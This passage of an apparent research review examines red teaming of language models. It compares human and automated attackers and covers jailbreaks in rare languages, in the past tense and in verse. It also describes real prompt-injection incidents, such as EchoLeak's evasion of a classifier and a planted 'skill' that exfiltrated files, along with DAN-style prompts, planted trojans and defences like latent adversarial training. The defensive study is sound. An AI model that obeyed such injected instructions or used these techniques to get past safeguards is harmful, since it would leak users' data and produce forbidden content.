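Dziemian and colleagues catalogued the techniques that human contestants used. They had language models describe the tricks in each attack submitted for judging, grouped the descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced these to 27 strategies, which they checked by hand. They then labelled all the contestants' attempts with these strategies and found an average of four per attempt. The table gives some examples.

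| Strategy | Attempts that used it | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving a plausible reason for the action | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Posing as the user or someone in authority | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Inventing earlier turns of the conversation | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Imitating the agent's own reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Switching language | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| Appealing to emotion | 1,152 | 1.6% |

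Contestants used a wide range of strategies, some far more often than others. They gave a plausible reason in about half of all attempts and switched language in fewer than 1%. The success rates don't isolate the effect of any one strategy, because most attempts combined several and some contestants used the same combination repeatedly.

A single idea could also produce many successes. One contestant wrote an attack that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The contest's total includes all 63 successful versions, but they give a developer only one technique to train against.

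There is no equally detailed count for GPT-Red. In an attack on a real vending-machine business run by an AI agent, it changed prices by posing as a trusted administrator. Contestants used the same general strategy in about 41% of their attempts. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red found a version of the strategy that worked, but it did not find a new kind of attack.

Nasr and colleagues looked at the techniques their automated search used, which included encodings, different languages, unusual formats, and disguises such as false system logs. On a quick reading, they noticed no completely new strategy. They didn't publish a similar assessment of the human contestants' attacks, so this doesn't show that people were more inventive.

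An automated attacker can use many more techniques if someone gives it a list. AUTOPI tries every entry in PIATLAS, a published catalogue of 34 injection techniques divided into 132 narrower ones. Damianakis and Psounis found that it succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques against one open-weight model, while none of the other attackers they ran exceeded 65%. This measures how well a machine can carry out known attacks, since a technique missing from the catalogue can't raise the score. AUTOPI also uses one narrow technique at a time, whereas human contestants usually combined several strategies.

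PIATLAS has 34 entries and the contest analysis has 27, but the two lists divide attacks in different ways, so the difference doesn't show that machines find more techniques. Damianakis and Psounis note that researchers still have no shared standard for what makes two techniques different.

People can also test outside the scenarios given to an automated attacker. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red teamers found GPT-4o sometimes imitated a user's voice without being asked. This harm was new, so it would not have been on an attacker model's fixed list of goals.

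In another case, OpenAI describes how CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, attacked one of OpenAI's agents. The centre's experts found ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless, then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. GPT-Red's usual training rules let it change only one tool response or a few files, which ruled out this kind of attack. Because that limit came from the set-up, a capable model with wider access might find such combinations too.

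### Combining people and machines

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes dividing the work between people and models. Outside experts explore a new model, including areas that its safety policies don't yet cover, and staff turn their findings into tests that can run automatically on later models. Attacker models then produce examples in much larger numbers. OpenAI wrote at the time that such attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that didn't work.

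OpenAI's proposed remedy automated more of the creative work. One model generated goals for the attacker model, which was also rewarded for novel attacks.

The Crucible data allow a rough comparison between automation alone and automation combined with manual work. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of the challenges they attempted, and those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%. This doesn't show that human involvement hurts, because users whose first script worked had no reason to try anything else, which probably left more of the difficult cases in the mixed group. People also wrote or chose the scripts in the "purely automated" group.

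Nasr and colleagues have better evidence that human knowledge can help an automated attacker. One of the defences they tested, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON attributes them to planted instructions. Without details of the defence, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time against an agent using a Llama model. When the researchers supplied those details, the search itself quickly devised attacks that behaved differently during the summarising task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

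Wallace and colleagues also found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or general advice about strategy. A red team could use this to turn one person's idea into attacks on hundreds of tasks. But the examples might narrow what GPT-Red tries, so the team would still need some runs without them.

Another approach is to give the attacker model a human persona, such as a nurse or a fraudster, so that it draws on knowledge it might not otherwise use. Nasr and colleagues included a persona in their search attacker's instructions, but their results don't separate its effect from that of the other instructions. STAR similarly had human testers imitate specified kinds of user.

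A persona could easily change an attack's subject and tone without changing its technique. To find out whether personas can replace a more varied team, researchers would have to compare, for example, the techniques an attacker uses when playing a nurse with those that actual nurses use.

### Do people and machines miss the same attacks?

People and machines find some of the same attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe the imitation of a target's own reasoning as a novel attack that GPT-Red discovered independently. People in the 2025 contest used the same general strategy, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies. GPT-Red's versions may be more elaborate, since the contest's label also covers crude attempts.

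In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, a crowd of people succeeded in every scenario where the automated search did, and also in the nine where it failed. The search therefore missed weaknesses that the crowd could find, but the comparison doesn't show whether the crowd used a different technique or a better version of one the search had tried.

GPT-5.6's resistance to the contest's human attacks is a weaker hint that GPT-Red's attacks cover much of what people tried, because other improvements in the model may explain that resistance.

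Human red teamers may have explored language switching too little. Contestants rarely tried it, while Nasr and colleagues' automated search tried several languages. But contestants may have had good reason to avoid it, because its success rate was low.

Few studies have directly measured how much the techniques found by people and machines overlap. In all the comparisons described here, researchers either reported only success rates or examined only one side's techniques. To measure the overlap, they would need to classify both sides' successful attacks on the same targets using one list of techniques, then count the techniques that only one side used.

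Knowing how much their findings overlap would help a developer decide whether to pay for both human and machine red teaming. Suppose 100 techniques work against a model, and people and machines each find 70. If they find the same 70, adding the second source finds nothing new. If each misses techniques independently of the other, they find about 91 between them, and if they miss entirely different techniques, they find all 100. Attacker models learn from text that people wrote, and some, like Shade, also train on techniques from human contests, so they are probably more likely to miss the techniques that people miss. Self-play should reduce this overlap, because it can reward an attacker for finding a technique that nobody has written down.

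## Which attacks did testing miss and users or outsiders find?

Users and outside researchers discover some attacks only after a model's release. Since 2023, outsiders have got models to answer harmful requests by asking in Zulu, in the past tense or in verse, and security researchers have hijacked agents that companies were already selling. Developers may have known about some of these techniques and failed to block them, so not every case is necessarily a failure of the red team's imagination.

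### When is a missed attack a coverage gap?

A missed attack is a coverage gap if it works because the developer's collection had too few attacks of that kind. Three things need to be true:

- The attack worked on a model that its developer had already trained to resist attacks.
- Attacks from the same family were absent or rare in the known training or test data.
- Training on examples of the attack makes the model more resistant to it.

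The same failure can have other causes, such as weak training against a technique the developer already knows. In September 2023, a prompt called AIM had the most votes on a website where users shared jailbreaks. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tried it on GPT-4, and it succeeded with 56% of 520 harmful requests. Two other published tricks, encoding the request and dictating how the answer should begin, succeeded with 0.2% and 2.5%, perhaps because OpenAI had trained against them. OpenAI very likely knew about the most popular jailbreak on the site, although AIM may have spread too late for that version's training. If OpenAI did know about it, a more imaginative red team would not have helped.

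A model may also answer a dangerous request because it resembles a legitimate one. For example, a question about how people once made a weapon looks like a history question. Training on more examples of such questions will teach the model to refuse them, but it may then refuse real history questions too. An experiment that retrains a model therefore has to count wrongly refused requests as well as successful attacks.

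A new product feature can expose an agent to attacks that testing missed. Once an agent can access a user's files, a known attack can reach it through them, even if the model is as resistant as before.

Outsiders can rarely check what a developer trained on. According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the company fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on a large set of automatically generated injections that targeted sensitive information, but the announcement doesn't list the techniques. Damianakis and Psounis note that leading developers either judge the variety of their attacks by reading them or draw on unpublished sets of strategies. Researchers therefore tend to use a model's failures to infer what its training left out, which is close to circular.

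Anthropic's account of the pasted-text weakness in Claude Opus 5.5 is a rare exception, but Anthropic's testing found the weakness in early snapshots.

### Rarely tested languages

Yong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4's safety training carried over to languages with little text online. They put the 520 requests through Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried four languages with little text online succeeded with 79% of requests, while one who tried Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi succeeded with 11%. Both had four tries, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference.

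Safety training and benchmarks at the time focused on English and a few other major languages, which makes a coverage gap likely. But OpenAI had not published the attacks used to train GPT-4, and Yong and colleagues could not retrain the model to see whether examples in Zulu would have helped.

The simple version of this attack now mostly fails. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu (the language Yong and colleagues call Zulu). They used the 47 harmful requests that had survived machine translation best. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of them, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the low rates to changes in the models' safeguards. Developers may have noticed the gap and closed it, but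 the study doesn't document what they changed, and newer models may simply be better at refusing.

The same models did much worse in conversations. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 of the multi-turn jailbreaks that Li and colleagues' red teamers had recorded in 2024. In English, between 53% and 84% succeeded, depending on the model. On average, 73% succeeded in English but only 49% in machine-translated isiZulu, largely because poor translation garbled the requests. When native speakers corrected the text and adapted to the model's replies, the rates rose to 62% in isiZulu and 88% in English. These figures are inflated because every conversation had already worked on some model. Still, the attack worked better in English, so isiZulu was no longer the main weakness.

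### The past tense

The best evidence for a coverage gap comes from a simple attack that rewords harmful requests as questions about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 requests this way, up to 20 times each. As judged by GPT-4, GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording, and 88% within 20. (A different judge model put the last figure at 65%.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance rose from 0% to 53%.

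The models tested included R2D2, the chat model that came with HarmBench. Its developers had reported training it against strings of text that an algorithm had optimised to break a model's refusals. Past-tense questions are nothing like these strings, and R2D2 complied with 98% of the requests reworded this way, compared with 23% of the direct ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, paired each with a refusal, and mixed the pairs with ordinary conversations in different proportions. They tested the resulting models on the other 50 harmful requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

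| Refusals as a share of training data | Past-tense attack succeeds within 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Examples of the attack clearly helped. The attack therefore meets all three conditions, though no single model demonstrates them all, because only R2D2 has known training attacks and the researchers retrained only GPT-3.5 Turbo.

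The table also shows a conflict with helpfulness. Adding a small share of refusals to the training data cut the attack's success by two thirds with little loss of helpfulness, but stopping it completely meant refusing 22% of the harmless requests. Results from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also suggest this conflict. The attack succeeded with 78% of requests, although many of the answers were too general to be of much use. In successful jailbreaks, the summary of the model's reasoning often noted that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical. Training on examples of past-tense attacks could correct that misjudgement too, so a coverage gap and a conflict with helpfulness can both be part of the explanation.

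Andriushchenko and Flammarion retrained the model themselves through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the table shows the trade-offs a fix might involve, not what OpenAI did. OpenAI put a filter in front of the o1 models to block harmful requests. It stopped 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so this second layer of defence had much the same weakness as the model.

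The size of the gap varied by model. Rewording requests as questions about the future worked for 61% of requests to GPT-4o but only 5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o seems to have been vulnerable to several kinds of rewording, and Claude mainly to the past tense.

### Verse

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues published *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, for which they wrote 20 poems that each ended in a harmful instruction. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers, and on average 62% of the poems succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20, GPT-5 answered two and GPT-5 Nano answered none.

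The researchers had selected these poems by hand, so they also used a model to turn 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse. The average success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse, with large differences between developers.

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

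(One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, actually did slightly better against verse than against prose, so "universal" overstates the result.)

A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), attributes the effect to a gap in training data: pretraining includes a great deal of poetry, but the data that teaches models to refuse includes few poems. This is plausible, but it is inferred from how the models behaved, because developers don't publish that data. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained on more unusual styles, or their models may be more robust in general. Bisconti and colleagues didn't train a model on verse, so there is no direct evidence that examples would help. Verse is probably a coverage gap, but the evidence is weaker than it is for the past tense.

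"Poetry" may also be the wrong name for what testing missed. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested 30 pairs of harmful prompts, one in prose and one in verse, on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, adding or removing one poetic device at a time. Adding rhyme turned seven of the 30 prose refusals into harmful answers. In all seven, making the prompt rhyme had meant replacing words that usually trigger a refusal. Only moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose version into the poem consistently changed the outcome.

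Qwen's internal attention patterns reliably distinguished poems from prose but were much worse at predicting whether an answer would be harmful. Detecting the poetic form apparently didn't help the model detect the harm. Sorokoletova and colleagues also cite a finding that folktales work slightly better than poems. The family of attacks that testing missed may therefore be harmful requests, in any style, that avoid the usual vocabulary. A developer who responded by training on poems could easily leave the model vulnerable to folktales.

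### Prompt injections in products

A missing technique explains reported injections in real products less well. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), the paper that introduced PIATLAS, examines 13 incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026. It sorts the techniques in each incident into six classes by which part of the injected text the attacker changes.

EchoLeak, an attack disclosed in June 2025, could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data through an email, without the user clicking anything. The attacker addressed the instructions to the human recipient and phrased them as routine steps, which got them past a classifier that screened for injections. In another case, from August 2025, a plain instruction in a source-code comment could make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code on the user's computer.

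All 13 incidents used plain manipulation of the instruction, such as a direct command or an order to ignore earlier ones. Five also imitated a trusted source, and none used more than three of the six classes. Many of the attacks depended on how the text reached the agent or how the data got out, for instance through a hidden comment on a web page or the address of an image. A red team that knew every technique involved could still have missed these attacks if it hadn't tested those routes.

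VentureBeat describes a similar attack on Cowork, an Anthropic product that can work with files on a user's computer. Researchers at PromptArmor planted a document disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions for the agent. The agent then sent private data out through Anthropic's web domain, which the product's restrictions allowed. The attack worked with Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Better training might have made the models ignore the document, but the restrictions also left attackers a way to get data out.

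These incidents therefore suggest gaps in the settings developers tested more than in their lists of techniques. The sample is small, though, and includes only incidents that somebody found and chose to disclose, mostly in systems connected to many tools.

Developers have responded partly by training their models on more prompt injections. Google DeepMind says its fine-tuning significantly lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5, but warns that determined attackers may still find new weaknesses. Later models do better on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios worked on Claude Opus 5. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 did far worse in coding against Gray Swan's stronger attacker.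 These figures don't show whether Anthropic had trained on attacks like those in the incidents.

### Attacks collected from users

Users also share jailbreaks, and researchers collect them. The best known is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which gave its name to a 2023 study of such prompts by Shen and colleagues. Marx and Dunaiski describe DAN as a combination of two strategies: the user tells the model to play an uncensored alter ego, and declares that the usual rules don't apply to this character. In 2022, Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers never tried role-play. Ordinary users, who had no brief and weren't paid per conversation, developed many prompts based on it.

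Official tests can include prompts from these collections. Of the 24 attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis took from Agent-SafetyBench, 20 are jailbreaks of this sort, including DAN and AIM. Testing with them is better than ignoring them, but it shows only that a model resists prompts anyone could have copied from a website years ago.

Public collections are also far from complete. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets, including entries to several contests, into PICorpus, which has 444,498 distinct attack instructions. These are mainly in English, and those aimed at agents disproportionately target email assistants. The security company Lakera holds more than 40 million submissions to Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model, but has not released the full logs.

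Injections also appear on ordinary websites. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. A developer could use these as examples of real attacks, but attackers who only want to exploit poorly defended agents have little reason to use their best techniques.

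### Benchmarks and a live defence

Damianakis and Psounis labelled two sets of injections to compare standard tests with what attackers try against a system that resists them. One set contains all 4,663 templates from 13 public benchmarks. The other is a random sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attacks after seeing how its defences responded. A language model assigned the labels, which closely matched a blind check by one of the researchers on 300 examples.

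Agent Security Bench (ASB) supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and contains almost no examples of four of the six classes. The table therefore includes a column that excludes ASB, calculated roughly from the paper's figures. The columns add up to more than 100% because an attack can belong to several classes.

| Class of technique | All benchmarks | Without ASB | Live contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
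| Manipulating the instruction itself | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Imitating a trusted source | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Disguising the text, as with codes or other languages | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Giving a reason to comply, such as urgency or authority | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Changing the situation, as with role-play or fiction | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Dictating the form of the answer | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Without ASB, the difference in social pressure is much smaller, but the other two large differences remain. Disguised text is still about seven times as common in the contest as in the benchmarks.

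Researchers commonly test defences for agents on benchmarks that are narrower than these averages suggest. ASB and InjecAgent each cover two of the six classes of attack, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn each cover four. (Damianakis and Psounis count a class if it appears in at least 5% of templates.) None of the four benchmarks contains an attack that changes the situation. A good score on one of them is therefore evidence about two to four classes of attack.

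The contest's mix of attacks isn't an ideal to copy. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second contest achieved their goal, so the last column shows what people tried rather than what worked. The email assistant's defences included classifiers that screened incoming text, which gave contestants a good reason to disguise their attacks. Disguise might be wasted effort against an agent with no such filter. The mix also comes from a single contest with one type of assistant.

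Contestants had their own habits and rarely wrote attacks that changed the model's apparent situation. Such attacks can work well, as the fake simulation in Dziemian and colleagues' later contest shows. A developer who combined the public benchmarks with the LLMail-Inject attacks would still have few examples of them.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks can also be a starting point for stronger ones. In preliminary tests on models including GPT-6 Sol, Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to revise the attacks repeatedly. They report that a high share of tasks failed at least once, but they don't yet give the figure.

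### Do new attacks just recombine old techniques?

If most "new" attacks combine techniques that red teamers already know, limited imagination is a smaller problem than it looks, because a developer could train a model on the known techniques and expect that training to cover the combinations.

PIATLAS provides some support for this view. The median benchmark template combines three techniques from two classes, and 77% of templates draw on only one or two classes. Damianakis and Psounis also checked the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier classification schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. Several attacks that seemed new when they appeared also fit the six classes. For example, planting instructions in an agent's memory delivers familiar text by a new route, and forging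 a model's own reasoning counts as inventing earlier turns of the conversation. By that standard, the most striking attack that GPT-Red discovered was a variation on a known kind of attack.

But the classes are so broad that it would be hard to write an attack that didn't fit. Any plain command counts as manipulating the instruction, and "rewording" is listed as a technique. PIATLAS covers injections, not jailbreaks, but by its definitions a request in verse would probably count as reworded, and one in the past tense might too. Rewording was already known in 2024, yet GPT-4o still answered most of the past-tense requests. Being able to classify an attack afterwards doesn't mean that anyone would have thought of it beforehand, or that the model had been trained against it.

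The number of possible combinations is also a problem. A red team could work through all 63 combinations of six classes in an afternoon, but there are 5,984 ways to choose three of PIATLAS's 34 techniques. The 4,663 benchmark templates contain 631 different combinations of any size. Many of the untried combinations are surely pointless, but nobody can tell which without testing them.

Most new injections therefore seem to recombine existing techniques. This should reassure a developer only if a model that resists two techniques separately also resists them together. AUTOPI doesn't test this, because it uses one narrow technique at a time.

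### Patching from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied an indirectly related question in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through and asked how quickly a developer could block them afterwards. They used six known strategies, including gradual escalation over a conversation, requests in code, and long prompts full of examples of bad behaviour.

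The defence started with one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarised how the example worked, then wrote imitations aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues used the imitations to train a filter that screens requests before they reach the model, and adjusted it to block no more harmless requests than before. They then attacked three filtered models with new examples of the same strategies and with variants that were not in the filter's training data.

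On average, the patch cut the success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for the variants. An attack that had worked half the time would then work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% of the time as a variant. Several variants combined attack strategies. One added misspellings and translated words to an automatically refined prompt, and another encoded each message of a gradually escalating conversation. So the patch also protected against recombined attacks, though somewhat less well.

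Much of the filter's protection came from the imitations. When it trained only on repeated copies of the single example, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. Another defence, which had a language model write text patterns for blocking attacks, did well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect against variants than the filter did.

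However, the variants closely resembled the originals. For example, a filter given one cipher was tested on Morse code, and a filter given a long prompt was tested on a longer one. The results give little evidence about unrelated families, such as whether an example in code would help a filter catch an attack written as a poem. The attackers also didn't adapt to the patched filter, and Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the patching works might design attacks to get around it.

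The study patched a filter and left the model unchanged. Two results suggest that patching a model can also work, though with more examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed 394 examples to stop the past-tense attack, and the model then refused more harmless requests. More recently, GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted imitations of its own reasoning far better than GPT-5.1 did, though other improvements may explain part of the difference.

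Rapid patching also depends on somebody noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues suggest monitoring how people use the model and paying outsiders to report jailbreaks. They think rapid patching is best suited to cases where each failure does little harm and an attacker needs many successes, because a patch can't stop the first successful attacks.

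## Can a model be trained against attacks nobody has thought of?

Rapid patching needs at least one example of an attack. Developers can also try to defend a model without examples by disturbing its internal workings, training it on written rules or undisguised harmful requests, or limiting what an agent can do. Each of these methods relies on an assumption instead of a list of attacks, and the developer's choices can still leave gaps.

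### Disturbing the model from the inside

In latent adversarial training, the developer alters the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and answer) rather than the input. The bookshop's developer wouldn't need to think of the librarian scene. A program would search for a change to the activations that makes the assistant reveal the novel's ending, and the developer would train the assistant to withhold the ending despite that change.

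Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the goal as

min_θ Σ_i max_δ_i L( g( f(x_i) + δ_i ), y_i ), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

Here x_i is an input and y_i is the output the developer wants. The function f is the first part of the model, which turns the input into activations, and g is the rest, which turns activations into an output. δ_i is the change added to the activations, and ε is the largest size allowed for it. The loss L measures how far the output is from y_i. The inner step (max) finds the change that increases the loss most, and the outer step (min) adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce that loss. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds δ_i to the input.

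The method assumes that attacks which look different as text have similar effects inside the model. If so, one disturbance can represent many prompts, including some that nobody has written. Casper and colleagues note that some disturbances correspond to no possible input. Training against those may be wasted, but because the search doesn't require a matching input, it can go beyond known attacks.

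The tests of latent adversarial training, from before 2025, used small models. One test exposed an image classifier to 18 kinds of attack that were absent from its training. Latent training improved a combined measure of accuracy with and without an attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was only 1.1% for a text classifier tested on passages that people had written to fool Redwood Research's injury classifier.

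Casper and colleagues also planted trojans in models, failures that only a particular cue sets off, and then trained the models without showing them the cues. In a Llama 2 chat model, latent training removed the same trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another. With some settings, either method made a trojan more entrenched. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

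In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B against disturbances to its internal activations that were chosen to make it produce a particular harmful answer. They combined this with refusal training and similar disturbances to its embeddings. With this training, the success rate of GCG, an algorithm that searches for text strings that break a model's refusals, fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. The success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%.

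Refusal training alone had already cut these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so the disturbances account for only part of the improvement. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model manually by posing as a history student.

A targeted search requires the developer to know what a harmful answer looks like. Sheshadri and colleagues removed trojans from five models without knowing the triggers, but they knew roughly what kind of response each trigger produced. Experiments with deliberately hidden triggers show that training can miss a failure when testers cannot guess what triggers it.

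### How latent training still leaves gaps

The latent-trained model was one of four defences that Scale AI's red teamers attacked in 2024. Li and colleagues report that people jailbroke it for 75.4% of the 240 harmful requests, while six automated attacks together succeeded for 10.0%. However, a successful human attack took 17.3 minutes on average, longer than for any of the other three defences. One red teamer found that a favourite trick, asking for the opposite of the intended answer, almost never worked on it, but succeeded by asking for a different tone.

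An automated attack later did even better. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested a latent-trained Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 9% of them, and an attack called Inpainting succeeded on 94%. Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. The attacker supplies a harmful answer, and the diffusion model writes a prompt that could plausibly have come before it.

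Hu and colleagues attribute this to a gap like the one Zhang and colleagues found in image classifiers. Training protects a small neighbourhood around each prompt in the training set, but those prompts cover little of natural language. A request in the past tense or another language can fall outside all of these neighbourhoods.

The researchers therefore used the diffusion model to generate 1,000 more prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best. They then trained the target model on these prompts with disturbances added to the prompts' embeddings. At least one of five attacks still succeeded for 36% of the test requests, compared with 94% for the latent-trained model and 77% for the best earlier method.

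Almost all of this improvement came against Inpainting, which now succeeded for 32% of requests. GCG succeeded for 8%, about the same as before. But Inpainting had also supplied the training prompts, so this test, too, used attacks from a familiar source. Resistance to Inpainting carried over to a different benchmark's requests, but that is only weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

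Hu and colleagues also prove a guarantee of sorts:

| R_natural − R_generated | ≤ 2Md

R_natural is the model's average loss on harmful exchanges in natural language, and R_generated is its average loss on exchanges with generated prompts. M is the largest possible loss, and d measures how much the generated prompts differ from natural ones. The better the diffusion model imitates natural prompts, the more closely training reflects the real risk. But the guarantee covers only the average loss, so the model may still fail when an attacker chooses a prompt that hardly anyone else would write.

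The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time after training on the single best prompt for each behaviour, 22% after training on the best 16, and 61% after training on the 16 least effective. The full method also made the model less helpful, reducing the share of requests it complied with from 66.0% to 46.4% on a benchmark that tests for needless refusals.

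Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, attribute the weakness to narrow behaviour inside the model. Earlier methods find one disturbance at a time, usually aimed at a fixed harmful answer, so the model is mostly trained against plain compliance. A real jailbreak may draw out the same harmful content in the form of role-play, computer code or text in another language.

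Their method learns many disturbances together. It adds each one at an early layer of the model and measures c_k, the average shift that disturbance k causes at a deeper layer across a batch of harmful requests. It then makes the nuclear norm of the matrix C = [c_1, …, c_K] as large as possible. This norm obeys

‖C‖_* ≤ ‖c_1‖ + … + ‖c_K‖

and the two sides are equal only when all the shifts are at right angles to one another. Large shifts raise the score, but two shifts in the same direction add less than two in different directions. The search therefore gets credit for variety without anyone listing the varieties. Among the disturbances it found were some that produced role-play, code and answers in other languages.

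The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attack | Original model | Latent training with one target | Latent training with many disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised strings (GCG) | 49.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Prompts refined by search (TAP) | 34.3 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Other languages | 15.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Requests hidden in code | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |

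The new method helped a lot against requests hidden in code, where the older one had barely helped. It also caused fewer needless refusals. After the new training, the model refused 12.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 21.5% after the older training and 5.6% before either.

Chen and colleagues learned 512 disturbances and found that training on the 64 most dissimilar worked as well as training on all of them. They conclude that variety matters more than number. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because any 64 might have been enough. They didn't test 64 similar disturbances, or 64 chosen at random.

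They acknowledge that the search still covers only activations close to the model's ordinary ones. The developer decides how far from these the search can go. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, keeps each disturbance smaller than 6.0 and applies disturbances at four points in the model. Hu and colleagues set no maximum size and limited the number of search steps instead.

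A limit of 6.0 doesn't obviously correspond to particular kinds of jailbreak, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose a limit. If it is too small, the search can't reproduce the effect of an unusual attack, and if it is too large, the model is trained against states that no prompt would cause. Developers therefore try several values and keep whichever does best in testing, so the choice still depends on a list of attacks that somebody thought of.

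### Training on rules

A developer can also write down what a system may and may not produce, and generate training data from that. In January 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Their "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic then translates these and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the filters on the results.

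It is often reasonable to assume that forbidden content is easier to list than the ways of asking for it. A filter that recognises instructions for making a nerve agent can block them even if the user asked in verse or in the past tense.

Anthropic tested the filters by inviting people to break them. In the first contest, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power.

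Anthropic then built a more practical version. On 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and required about 24% more computation. In February 2025, 339 people attacked this version in a public contest with eight questions. Four of them broke through its defenses on all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. The public contest involved only slightly more hours of work than the first, so the prototype's clean record may have been partly due to how readily it refused requests.

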